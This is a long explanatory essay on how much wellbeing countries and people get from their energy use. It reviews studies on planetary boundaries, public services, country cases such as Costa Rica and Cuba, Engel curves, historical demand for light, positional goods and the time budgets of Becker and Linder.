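The engineering models describe a hypothetical world, but real countries show how much people actually get out of their energy. This depends heavily on how they use it. A litre of fuel can take an ambulance to a woman with a difficult birth or keep a car idling in traffic. The ambulance also needs a passable road, someone to answer the phone, a clinic with a midwife, and a way of paying for all three. Researchers call this combination of infrastructure, institutions and markets a provisioning system. The idea draws on the work of economists outside the mainstream who, according to *The transformation of provisioning systems from an integrated perspective of social metabolism*, study how a society supplies what its members need.

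### Basic needs and environmental limits

*A good life for all within planetary boundaries* (O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues, 2018) measures nearly 150 countries against seven environmental limits to see whether any country meets its people's needs without using more than its share of what the planet can sustain. The limits cover carbon emissions, nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water, plant growth, materials and a combined ecological footprint. The study divides each limit equally among the world's people and counts the resources used to make a country's imports. It also sets thresholds for eleven social outcomes, including nutrition, sanitation, secondary education, democracy, healthy life expectancy and life satisfaction.

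No country did well on both the limits and the social thresholds. Sixteen stayed within all seven limits, and only Austria, Germany and the Netherlands met all eleven thresholds. The United States met nine thresholds but exceeded every limit, while Sri Lanka exceeded no limits but met only three thresholds. Vietnam came closest to doing well on both, meeting six thresholds and exceeding only the carbon limit.

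O'Neill and colleagues conclude that everyone could probably have enough food, sanitation and electricity, and escape extreme poverty, without going far beyond the limits. Goals such as life satisfaction, secondary education and democracy would take two to six times the sustainable level of resources if the present relationships between resource use and these goals held. But that range comes from the typical resource use of countries near the threshold for each goal. Most strong democracies are rich, so they use a lot of resources, but holding elections takes very few. O'Neill and colleagues also found that most of these goals, apart from education, were only weakly related to resource use.

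The limits are also a poor guide to energy use. The carbon limit was the hardest to meet, and only 34% of countries stayed within it. But a country that replaced its coal plants with solar panels could emit far less carbon while using as much electricity.

*The Social Shortfall and Ecological Overshoot of Nations* (Fanning, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test for every year from 1992 to 2015, using six limits, and again found no country that passed. Over that period, the average country met one more social threshold and exceeded one more limit. Rich countries that already met most thresholds went from 3.0 to 3.5 times beyond their share of the limits, while their average social shortfall fell only from 1.7% to 1.4%. That small drop could reflect a ceiling effect rather than saturation, because the measure excludes improvement above the thresholds.

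In the most recent update, Fanning and Raworth (2025), in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, followed the world as a whole from 2000 to 2022. World GDP more than doubled. Across 21 social indicators, the median share of people falling short went from 47% to 35%, while the median excess over the environmental limits rose from 75% to 96%. They also compared groups of countries in 2017:

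| Countries by income | Share of world population | Median share of people falling short | Median excess over limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poorest 40% | 42% | 60% | 1% |
| Middle 40% | 43% | 29% | 96% |
| Richest 20% | 15% | 7% | 273% |

The share of people falling short is 31 percentage points lower in the middle group than in the poorest, while the excess is 95 points higher. From the middle group to the richest, the share falls by only another 22 points, while the excess rises by 177. Any of these groups could still include an unusually efficient country that the group figures don't show.

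### Public services, equality and extraction

Countries with similar energy use differ widely in how well they meet needs. *Socio-economic conditions for satisfying human needs at low energy use* (Vogel, Steinberger and colleagues, 2021) investigates why, using data from around 2012 for 106 countries. It covers six needs: healthy life expectancy, nourishment, clean water, sanitation, basic education and a minimum income.

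Only 29 countries met all six needs, and each used at least twice the 27 GJ of final energy per person that Vogel's team regard as globally sustainable. On the average curve, a country meets all six at about 60 GJ, roughly four times Millward-Hopkins's modelled minimum, but 30% of the countries above 60 GJ still fell short on at least one.

To test whether, say, good public services change what a country gets from its energy, they fitted this equation:

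S = a + b₁E + b₂P + b₃(E × P)

S is how well the country meets a need, E is the logarithm of its energy use, and P is the quality of its public services. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average country. S is also on a stretched scale that assumes an upper limit, as in Steinberger and Roberts's curve. The last term lets the benefit of energy depend on public services, because one more unit of E adds b₁ + b₃P to S.

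As an invented example, suppose a is 0, b₁ is 0.5, b₂ is 0.4 and b₃ is −0.2. The equation becomes S = 0.4 + 0.3E for a country whose services are one standard deviation better than average, and S = −0.4 + 0.7E for one whose services are one standard deviation worse. To reach an S of 0.5, the country with better services needs energy use about 0.3 standard deviations above average, and the other needs about 1.3. Each further standard deviation of energy use also raises S by less in the country with better services (0.3, compared with 0.7).

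Vogel and colleagues tested twelve factors this way. Countries using the same amount of energy met needs better if they had good public services, public health coverage, democracy, equal incomes, decent transport infrastructure, and wide access to electricity and clean fuels. They did worse if they depended on extracting natural resources or had fast-growing economies. Trade and foreign investment made no consistent difference. Most effects were strongest at low energy use.

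They then put three of the factors into one equation with energy use, this time without the interaction term. The table shows the change in each outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor. Results in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Energy use | Public services | Income equality | Extraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
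| Healthy life expectancy | 0.31 | 0.34 | (−0.04) | −0.30 |
| Nourishment | 0.54 | (0.13) | 0.23 | (−0.10) |
| Clean water | 0.43 | 0.24 | (0.07) | −0.29 |
| Sanitation | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| Basic education | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.09) | (−0.03) |
| Minimum income | 0.64 | (−0.02) | 0.20 | −0.19 |

Energy use is still the best predictor of five of the six outcomes. Public services predict healthy life expectancy slightly better than energy use does, while equality makes no detectable difference to it. So the results support the claim that institutions change what people get from energy, but not the claim that energy hardly matters.

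The equation also predicts that a country in the top tenth for public services and equality, and in the bottom tenth for extraction, would meet all six needs at or below about 27 GJ. Vogel and colleagues point out that Belgium already has this combination and that Germany and Austria come close. But these countries use far more than 27 GJ, and no country that uses less has institutions like theirs. The prediction therefore depends on the equation holding for a kind of country that doesn't exist. Good public services may partly depend on the wealth that comes with high energy use, in which case a low-energy Belgium would struggle to keep them.

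Another problem is how Vogel and colleagues measured the factors. They scored public services using the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, which relies on the opinions of experts, businesses and citizens. People who see healthy children and clean water probably rate the government higher. Extraction also looks worse because the energy figures are territorial, so they include the energy a country uses to extract materials for export.

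The result for economic growth is the least convincing. Vogel and colleagues used average growth from 2010 to 2012, which can't have determined how many years of schooling adults had received. Middle-income countries that are catching up tend to grow faster than rich ones, and they usually have worse schools and hospitals because they were poor until recently. That alone could make growth look harmful. Vogel and colleagues say they make no causal claims, but they still recommend that countries abandon growth beyond moderate affluence, and their data can't support that advice.

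### Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and Kerala

A single country where people live to 80 on a certain amount of energy proves that this is possible, which a regression can't do. The example doesn't show which policy was responsible, whether another country could copy it, or whether less energy would have been enough.

Costa Rica is the best-known example. Its life expectancy was nine years above Brazil's in 1990 and has since passed 80. Fanning and colleagues found that it turned resources into social outcomes more efficiently than any other country throughout the period from 1992 to 2015, though it too exceeded environmental limits by a growing margin.

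Costa Rica's health system probably helps explain why its people live well on little. In the 1970s, the government began sending health workers to rural homes to vaccinate children and give advice on hygiene. In the 1990s, it started assigning each neighbourhood to a small primary care team. A health worker on a motorbike uses very little fuel, and a vaccine or an early diagnosis can prevent a long stay in hospital. Costa Rica also abolished its army in the late 1940s, which left more money for schools and clinics.

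Costa Rica, like Senegal, relies on vaccines and medicines that high-energy countries developed. That doesn't explain why Costa Ricans lived so much longer than Brazilians, who could use the same medical knowledge that was raising the Preston curve everywhere. Costa Rica is also no longer poor, and it had a stable democracy and widespread schooling before most of its neighbours. A government that copied only its clinics might benefit much less from them.

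Sri Lanka made schools and hospitals free in the 1940s, when it was much poorer than Costa Rica is today, and its campaign against malaria saved many lives in the same decade. Jackson and colleagues put it among the ten countries that did best for their energy use. But in the University of Leeds' *A good life for all within the planet's means*, one of O'Neill's co-authors used it as an example of a country that lives sustainably but fails to meet basic needs. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the outcomes considered, because a country can keep people alive with few resources and still offer them few good jobs or little secondary schooling.

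When Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022, it couldn't import enough fuel, and its hospitals ran short of medicines. A poor country may use little energy at home, but it still needs to export enough to pay for what it can't make.

People in the Indian state of Kerala live several years longer than Indians on average, and governments there invested early in schools, clinics and land reform. But since the 1970s many of its workers have gone to the Gulf states and sent money home, so Kerala's present living standard depends partly on energy-hungry economies elsewhere. This money can't be the whole explanation, because Kerala was ahead of the rest of India in literacy and health before the Gulf boom. Emigration is much less of a problem for the Costa Rican case, since Costa Rica attracts large numbers of migrants from Nicaragua.

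### Cuba after the Soviet collapse

Cuba is unusual because its energy use fell suddenly. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Cuba lost its supply of cheap oil and much of its imported food. Buses stopped running, power cuts lasted for hours and farmers went back to oxen. Cubans walked and cycled far more and ate far less, and adults lost several kilograms on average.

The effects on health were mixed. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease fell in the years that followed, but diabetes became more common again once people regained the weight. Poor nutrition also contributed to an outbreak of nerve disease that damaged the eyesight of tens of thousands of people. More babies were born underweight, and death rates among the elderly rose for a time. Tens of thousands of Cubans left on rafts and small boats in the summer of 1994, which is strong evidence that they didn't think they were living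 well.

The crisis therefore shows that a country can lose much of its fuel without its life expectancy collapsing. It is weaker evidence about countries that never had the fuel, because Cuba entered the 1990s with plenty of doctors, hospitals and literate adults. It is also hard to separate the effect of less fuel from that of less food. The fall in heart disease probably came from both exercise and weight loss, and people can get more exercise without going hungry.

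Many researchers also distrust Cuba's figures. Cuban doctors are under pressure to meet targets for infant mortality, and critics suspect that they record some newborn deaths as stillbirths and push women with risky pregnancies towards abortion. Misrecorded deaths would greatly affect Cuba's rank in infant mortality but have less effect on its life expectancy. If five more babies in every 1,000 died than the statistics show, and each would otherwise have lived about 75 years, life expectancy would be about 0.4 years lower. Pressuring women to have abortions is harmful regardless of its effect on the statistics.

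### High satisfaction with little money

All these countries have modern hospitals and cash economies. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) covers people who have much less of either. The researchers interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, mostly Indigenous people and others who live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64% of the households received any cash during the study. People rated their satisfaction with life at an average of 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and four sites averaged more than 8. In the Gallup data, only countries with average incomes above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

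The sites varied widely. The last column gives the value per person of a short list of shop-bought goods, such as cooking pots, phones and motorbikes.

| Community | Average satisfaction | Goods per person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Farmers in western Guatemala | 8.6 | $560 |
| River people on the Juruá, Brazil | 8.4 | $232 |
| Tibetans in Shangri-la, China | 7.9 | $3,149 |
| Tsimane' in Bolivia | 6.3 | $141 |
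| Mongolians in the Ordos Desert, China | 5.3 | $4,376 |
| Farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | 5.1 | $4 |

Within this group, richer people were a little more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5% of the differences between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35%. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that trust, family ties and contact with nature matter more than money. People in different villages might also use the scale differently, especially as the researchers translated the question into many languages.

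The comparison with Gallup exaggerates the contrast. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder, while Galbraith's team asked about satisfaction. In the latest World Values Survey, which also asks about satisfaction, average answers were a point higher than Gallup's for the same countries and did not vary significantly with income across countries. Subtracting a point would lower the average for the 19 sites to 5.8, only slightly above 5.5, the highest average Gallup found in any country with an income below $4,500. The Guatemalan farmers would still average 7.6, as high as people in very rich countries.

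People may also have understood the question differently. At the four sites where interviewers gave examples of a satisfying or unsatisfying life, the average score was 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. Galbraith and colleagues note that the difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few sites the test could easily miss even a large effect. Results from other fieldwork are mixed. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier reports of high wellbeing among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people, with the most traditional Maasai the most satisfied. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral.

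Low money income also doesn't mean low consumption. Galbraith and colleagues estimated income from shop-bought goods and left out livestock, which is most of what a herding family owns. They compared their estimates with a study of 33 similar communities, where cash income was $593 per adult a year. Including crops, animals and wild products brought total income to $2,174, nearly four times as much. That is still very little by the standards of rich countries, so the main finding still holds.

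Lack of land is a bigger obstacle to treating these communities as a model for everyone. Mongolia has about 45 hectares per person, and herding uses most of that land. The world has about 1.6 hectares of ice-free land per person, including deserts and mountains. Eight billion people could not live by herding or foraging, but they might be able to copy these communities' close families and mutual trust.

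Life satisfaction also doesn't measure how long people live. Galbraith and colleagues acknowledge that some of the communities struggle to meet basic needs and stay healthy. A hedonist might say that a satisfied forager who dies at 55 lived better each year than a discontented office worker who dies at 85, but the forager had 30 fewer years. Costa Rica is a stronger example for anyone who cares about both satisfaction and lifespan, because its people live long and don't need an unusual amount of land.

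## Spending records: do wants run out?

People in some poor communities report high satisfaction, but most people in rich countries, who already have more than a decent living standard requires, keep earning and spending. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought they would eventually stop. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that people could then share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

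Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them makes them superior to others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather put their energy into something other than making money. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

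His forecast about income has roughly come true. British income per person more than tripled between 1950 and 2000 alone, according to Fouquet and Pearson's *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012). But full-time employees in rich countries still work more than twice his fifteen hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this partly to inequality, because well-off people took most of the productivity gains after working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Inequality could explain why a cleaner still works full time, but not why a well-paid lawyer does. Either the lawyer's absolute needs keep growing, or much of what they buy serves the second class of needs.

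### Engel curves

In 1857, the German statistician Ernst Engel reported that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. Economists call this Engel's law, and they call the relation between a household's income and its spending on one kind of good an Engel curve. They usually describe its steepness by an elasticity:

income elasticity = % change in spending on the good ÷ % change in income

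A good with an elasticity between 0 and 1 is a necessity, and one with an elasticity above 1 is a luxury. Engel's law means that food is a necessity, but not that people eventually want no more of it. If the elasticity of food is 0.5, a family whose income quadruples will spend twice as much on food, though this will be half as large a share of its income. Most of the extra money probably goes on restaurants and better ingredients, since rich people don't eat twice as many calories.

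If people stop wanting more of a good, its Engel curve should flatten at high incomes. Moneta and Chai (2014), in *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory*, note that economists often cite such flattening to explain why spending shifts between industries as countries grow richer. Moneta and Chai used British household data to examine how many goods this flattening applies to and whether it changes over time, which few had checked before.

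An Engel curve for a single year compares rich and poor households that can buy the same products. *Escaping Satiation Dynamics* (Chai and Moneta, 2014) points out that firms can respond to satiated demand by inventing new goods and services, which could shift the curve upwards, as happened with the Preston curve. German household records from 1978 to 1993 offer some evidence of this. In many categories where spending flattened between poorer and richer households, it became more responsive to income growth over time. A flat Engel curve is therefore good evidence that rich households have enough of the products sold that year, but weak evidence of what they will want in twenty years.

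### Seven centuries of light

Artificial light is a good test of whether wants run out because its quantity is easy to measure over long periods. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens, so burning one for an hour gives about 13 lumen-hours. A 60-watt incandescent bulb emits about 700 lumens. In Britain, the real price of light fell about 16,000-fold between the 1300s and 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*.

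The table shows Fouquet and Pearson's estimates for the United Kingdom, in 2000 prices. The last column is the price times the amount used, divided by income.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours per person | Share of income spent on light |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1750 | £14,500 | £2,000 | 1,300 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
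| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | 0.2% |

In 1800, the average person used as much light as one candle gives when burning for 14 minutes a day, including light in streets and workplaces. By 2000, the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs give when burning day and night. Use rose 50-fold during the twentieth century, while spending per person fell from about £64 to £33 a year. The fall in spending therefore did not mean that people wanted less light.

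#### Has demand levelled off?

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, found no sign of saturation. They fitted one formula to data from Britain since 1700 and from many countries around 2000:

light used per person = 0.0072 × income per person ÷ price of light

Under this formula, people always spend about 0.72% of their income on light. Doubling their income doubles the light they use, and so does halving its price. More efficient lamps would save no energy, because people would use enough extra light to cancel the saving. Lighting took an estimated 6.5% of the world's primary energy in 2005.

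Fouquet and Pearson doubt that people responded to income and prices in the same way for three centuries. If they had, British use of lighting per person would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually rose about 220-fold in the nineteenth century and only 50-fold in the twentieth.

The formula seems to fit well partly because the highest light use per person is about 230,000 times the lowest, which makes an error by a factor of two or three hard to see on the graph. The British figures that Tsao and colleagues use imply that the share of income spent on light fell from 2.1% in 1900 to 0.3% in 2000. Their figure for British use in 2000, 46 million lumen-hours per person, is 3.5 times Fouquet and Pearson's later estimate, but the share falls steeply with either figure.

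This is decent evidence that the British wanted additional light less and less, though it doesn't show that they had all they could use. Tsao and colleagues estimate that the average American used 136 million lumen-hours in 2001, about three times as much as the average Briton, with an income 40% higher and light at the same price.

Their breakdown of American use helps to show where a limit might come from:

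light used per person = brightness × hours lit × area lit per person

A typical office or living room is lit at about 500 lumens per square metre. If lights are on for 16 hours a day, Americans use enough light to cover about 46 square metres per person at that brightness. That area is plenty for most purposes. The hours can hardly increase, because people need darkness to sleep. But brightness could rise much further. An overcast day outdoors is about ten times as bright as a typical office, and a sunny day is 60 times as bright. If light were cheap enough, people might want brighter rooms to improve their mood in winter or to read more easily in old age.

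#### How responsiveness changed

Fouquet and Pearson estimated elasticities separately for overlapping fifty-year periods and averaged them for each decade:

| Decade | Income elasticity of light | Price elasticity of light |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1800s | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| 1850s | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| 1890s | 3.3 | −1.4 |
| 1950s | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2000s | 0.3 | −0.6 |

In the 1890s, a 10% rise in income went with about 33% more light. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that candles had only let people finish their chores, whereas gas and kerosene lamps let them work, study and socialise after dark. Once this had become ordinary, extra income raised demand much less. Demand still isn't satiated, though. At the most recent elasticity of 0.3, people would use about 23% more light each time their incomes doubled.

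The rise and fall are more reliable than the exact figures. Each estimate mixes data from several decades, and Fouquet and Pearson left out implausible results from around 1850 to 1870, which suggested that higher income sharply reduced the use of light. They accept that the estimation method could have produced some of the pattern.

Fouquet (2014), in *Long run demand for energy services*, found a similar pattern for heating, passenger transport and lighting over two hundred years. Income elasticities generally rose and then fell as Britain grew richer, though new technologies disrupted the trend. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* infers that energy demand responds most strongly to income in moderately developed countries. Satellite maps of light at night fit this, since Inside Lighting (2026) reports the largest national increases in China and India. European countries, by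 contrast, dimmed their lights within months when energy became expensive.

LED lamps provide a newer test of Tsao and colleagues' formula. American homes used 149 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity for lighting in 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A New DOE Study Characterizes the U.S. Lighting Market*, and 76 in 2020, according to Electrical Contractor's *Lighting revolution in two graphs*. The department's *DOE Publishes New Lighting Market Characterization for Baseline Year 2020* (2024) reports that LEDs rose from 8% to about 48% of the lights installed in American buildings over the same five years. If the formula applied over so short a period, Americans would have used enough extra light to prevent most of the fall in electricity use.

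They might still do so over several decades, since new uses of light take time to appear. Tsao doesn't expect demand to grow without limit, and says in Sandia National Laboratories' *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener* that there is no reason to fear that people will live in perpetual light.

### New goods and learned wants

A family that has enough light can still want a television, and new goods might keep adding to what people want.

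Chai and Moneta cite the economist Ulrich Witt among those who trace some needs to human biology. In *Learning to Consume* (2001), Witt argued that people are born with some wants, such as hunger, and learn others by association. Someone who often drinks coffee with friends may come to want coffee itself, then good coffee, then a machine to make it. Hunger stops after a meal, but the number of wants a person can learn has no obvious limit. Producers can also combine features that serve several wants, so a person with enough shoes to keep their feet dry may buy more for running or to look good at work.

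The economist Philip Trammell notes in *New Products and Long-Run Welfare* that researchers who estimate how fast extra consumption loses its value usually study people with access to roughly the same products. But long-run growth also brings new products, so the value of extra spending could fall much more slowly over a century than it does between poor and rich people today.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the wellbeing from each good is x ÷ (x + 1), where x is spending on that good, so no good can add more than one point. People divide their spending equally among the goods. One economy always has ten goods, and in the other someone invents a new good each time spending doubles.

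| Total spending | Wellbeing with ten goods | Wellbeing with one new good per doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 160 | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| 320 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 640 | 9.8 | 15.6 |

Wellbeing approaches a limit of ten when the set of goods is fixed, but with new goods it keeps rising by one to two points per doubling, much like the logarithmic curve in the surveys. This happens even though people have nearly all they want of every good they buy. Flat Engel curves are therefore consistent with life satisfaction that doesn't flatten against the logarithm of income.

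The example assumes that each invention adds to the older goods, but many new products replace old ones. Streaming has largely replaced the video shop, so a household that pays for streaming doesn't get the benefit of both. New goods can also create the want they satisfy, as Parfit's drug does. Antibiotics support Trammell's view much better, because people wanted to survive infections long before there was a cure.

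### Buying more years of life

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that rich people will want to spend more and more on staying alive. In the simplest version of their model, a person divides income between health care, which lengthens life, and all other consumption, which makes each year better:

lifetime wellbeing = years of life × wellbeing per year

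Extra consumption makes each year only slightly better once a person is rich. An extra year of life, however, adds a whole year at the person's current level of wellbeing. The amount of consumption that someone would give up for another year is:

value of a year = wellbeing per year ÷ wellbeing added by one more unit of consumption

If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption c, measured so that life is barely worth living at c = 1, then a year of life is worth c × ln c units of consumption. That is 23 units for someone who consumes 10 units a year, and 60 for someone who consumes 20. Doubling consumption makes a year of life 2.6 times as valuable, so health should take a growing share of the budget. Hall and Jones assumed that the value of extra consumption falls faster than this, which strengthens the effect. They projected that the best share for Americans to spend on health would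 probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century, compared with about 15% in 2000.

In the model, diminishing returns are a reason to want more money. The less a second car adds to a good life, the more sense it makes to spend the money on living longer. Most people also want extra healthy years for reasons that have nothing to do with outdoing their neighbours.

It is less clear whether the extra spending adds those years of life. The United States spends more on health care per person than any other country, but its life expectancy is lower than its income would predict. In the trial that paid poor Americans $1,000 a month, recipients' physical health didn't improve. Hall and Jones explain why people would pay a great deal for longer life, but they can buy it only if medicine can provide it. If a drug that slows ageing becomes available, demand could be enormous, even among people who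 don't want a bigger house.

### What richer people's spending does to energy use

*Large inequality in international and intranational energy footprints* (Oswald, Owen and Steinberger, 2020) estimates how much energy people at different incomes use in 86 countries. It combines household spending with data on the energy needed to produce each kind of good, including imports.

They found that energy-intensive goods tend to be luxuries. Spending on vehicle fuel, flights and holidays rises faster than total spending, while spending on food, heating and household electricity rises more slowly. If total spending is ten times as high, energy use is about three times as high for an item with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 32 times as high for an item with an elasticity of 1.5. The poorer half of the people in the study used less than 20% of the energy, which was less than the richest 5% used.

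The link between luxury and energy could change, however, because it reflects what rich people bought and how those things worked in the years Oswald and colleagues studied. Spending on health care, education or art could rise a great deal without energy use rising as much, and electric vehicles need much less final energy than petrol cars to travel the same distance.

### Positional goods

Economic growth can't give everyone the best view of the lake. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Some are scarce because few exist, such as unspoilt beaches close to a city. Others are scarce by definition, since only a tenth of workers can hold the most senior tenth of jobs.

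Suppose a lake has room for 50 houses. A thousand families want one, and the richest 50 live there. If everyone's income doubles, the same 50 families will still live there, at roughly twice the price. Any one family could have moved there if only its own income had risen, so every family has a reason to work harder, but they gain nothing when they all do. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

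Positional goods overlap with Keynes's second class of needs but aren't the same. A family might want the lake only for the quiet, and be just as happy if its neighbours had lakes too. Keynes might have counted the desire for quiet as an absolute need, but growth still can't meet it for everyone.

Competition for positional goods doesn't always use many resources. When the price of lakeside land doubles, buyers hand more money to sellers, who can spend it on something else. But if people compete for senior jobs by taking extra degrees, they use up years of study and teachers' work. If a second degree only puts an applicant ahead of people with one, the extra study doesn't get people better jobs overall. A larger car bought to impress the neighbours also takes more steel and fuel.

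Hirsch's argument is strongest for land and senior jobs, and weaker for status as a whole. People can seek respect in many separate groups, such as choirs, chess clubs and churches, and a person who has low status at work may be admired in one of them. A society with more such groups could give more people a high position without more material goods.

### The price of an ideal life

Asking people how much they want is more direct than examining what they buy. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked nearly 8,000 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and then choose one of several lotteries to enter, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. Participants were told that their chance of winning was the same for every prize.

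In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In some countries, most people chose no more than $1 million. Only a minority in each country chose the largest prize, $100 billion. If wants were unlimited, as economics textbooks often assume, nearly everyone should have chosen it, since they could have given away whatever they didn't need.

The result is good evidence that most people don't think of an ideal life as one with endless money, but much weaker evidence that human wants are small. At a return of 4%, $10 million provides $400,000 a year. Giving $10 million to each of the world's eight billion people would take $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Even $1 million each would far exceed the world's present wealth.

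The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to give up a prize. Some people may have chosen a modest one to avoid seeming greedy, or because they couldn't picture what $100 billion would be for. Others may have feared attention from thieves and relatives. Someone who has $10 million might come to want $50 million after getting to know richer people. Respondents could also imagine being rich while most others weren't, which would make positional goods easier to get.

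### Wanting more and being better off

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom returns to Keynes's forecast and asks what money could still buy for people who already have plenty of ordinary goods. He suggests that medicine might one day offer increasingly expensive treatments, each adding some healthy years or making a person more intelligent or attractive. People might also want goods not yet invented, or higher status than others. They might have projects larger than their own lives, such as relieving suffering or building something magnificent. Someone who wants to help as many others as possible could use any amount of money.

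People could keep working to gain healthy years, a higher position or the means to help strangers, but these make people better off in different ways. Ten extra healthy years would benefit almost anyone on almost any theory of wellbeing. A higher position may benefit the person who gains it, but someone else loses it. A project to help strangers mostly benefits the strangers, and might leave the donor less comfortable. If the donor still prefers to give, the spending shows what they value, which can be much broader than their own wellbeing.

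Spending is therefore reliable evidence of what people want at the prices they face, but less reliable about what makes their lives better. Even a desire theorist can accept that people buy some things by mistake, such as a treadmill they expect to use every day but hardly touch. Still, the Swedish lottery winners' lasting gain in life satisfaction suggests that at least some of what they wanted money for did them good.

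The opposite mistake is also possible, since people may not want what they have never tried. British families in 1800 bought very little light, and many probably didn't feel deprived because they had never had more. When their descendants could afford to read after dark, they bought hundreds of times as much.

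## Time budgets as a limit on consumption

Someone who can afford hundreds of times as much light as their ancestors still has only 24 hours a day to use it. Consumption takes time as well as money, though economists long counted only the money. Becker (1965) counted both in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*. In his model, people combine the goods they buy with their time to produce activities, and they get wellbeing from these activities rather than directly from the goods. Seeing a play, for example, takes a ticket and an evening.

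### Becker's two constraints

The first constraint is on money. Let x be the goods used in each activity, p their price, w hourly pay, L hours of work, and V income from other sources, such as rent:

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … = V + wL

The second is on time. If h is the hours spent on each activity, including sleep, then:

h₁ + h₂ + … = 24 − L

People can turn time into money by working longer, so the two constraints combine into one:

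(p₁x₁ + wh₁) + (p₂x₂ + wh₂) + … = V + 24w

The right side is what someone would earn by working around the clock, which Becker calls full income. On the left, each activity costs the price of its goods plus the pay given up while doing it. When pay rises, slow activities become more expensive relative to quick ones.

Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes $5 of ingredients and two hours, including the cooking, and a restaurant dinner takes $45 and one hour.

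| Hourly pay | Full price of dinner at home | Full price of dinner out |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $25 | $55 |
| $40 | $85 | $85 |
| $100 | $205 | $145 |

As pay rises, time spent cooking means more lost earnings, so eating at a restaurant becomes cheaper than cooking at home even if the bill stays the same. Becker used this reasoning to explain why Americans had a reputation for wasting food, keeping close track of time, and grilling steaks instead of cooking stews, which take longer.

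The model may also explain why Keynes's well-paid lawyer still works full time, since the lawyer gives up more pay than a cleaner does by taking an hour off. But higher pay also lets the lawyer afford more free time, and the model alone can't show which effect is larger. Becker thought working hours had fallen over the long run mainly because time-consuming activities were luxuries. He acknowledged that nobody had tested the theory much.

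The effect of extra income also depends on its source. A lottery prize raises unearned income (V) but not the wage (w), so it gives the winner no new reason to hurry. A pay rise does, because it increases the earnings lost with each hour of free time. The Swedish lottery results may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a pay rise.

### Linder's harried consumers

The Swedish economist Staffan Linder was gloomier. He argued, in Hirschman's (1973) summary, that people who become more productive can buy more goods but have hardly any more time to use them. The "goods intensity" of their free time rises, and they feel harried because they try to do several things at once or in quick succession.

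Linder (1970), in *The Harried Leisure Class*, also asked if consumption would reach a maximum. Context Institute gives the assumptions of his example. A worker has 16 hours a day, and the output of one hour's work takes half an hour to maintain and half an hour to consume. If productivity is q times its starting level, the hours have to satisfy:

hours of work × (1 + q) = 16

| Productivity | Hours of work | Hours of maintenance | Hours of consumption | Goods consumed |
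|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |

Consumption cannot exceed 16 units of goods, however productive the worker becomes. But this limit depends on each unit taking an hour to maintain and consume. If people cut that to half an hour, the limit doubles to 32.

In *The Harried Leisure Class*, Linder argued that as pay rises, it makes sense for people to save time by replacing goods instead of maintaining them and by thinking less about what to buy, and he expected them to do so. A shortage of time can then increase the use of materials. Someone who replaces a radio every five years instead of repairing it for twenty uses four times as many radios for the same amount of listening.

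Saving time doesn't always take more energy, though. Marginal Revolution's *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023) gives fast food and films on demand as examples of what people choose when their incomes double but their days stay the same length. Watching a film at home uses far less energy than driving to a cinema.

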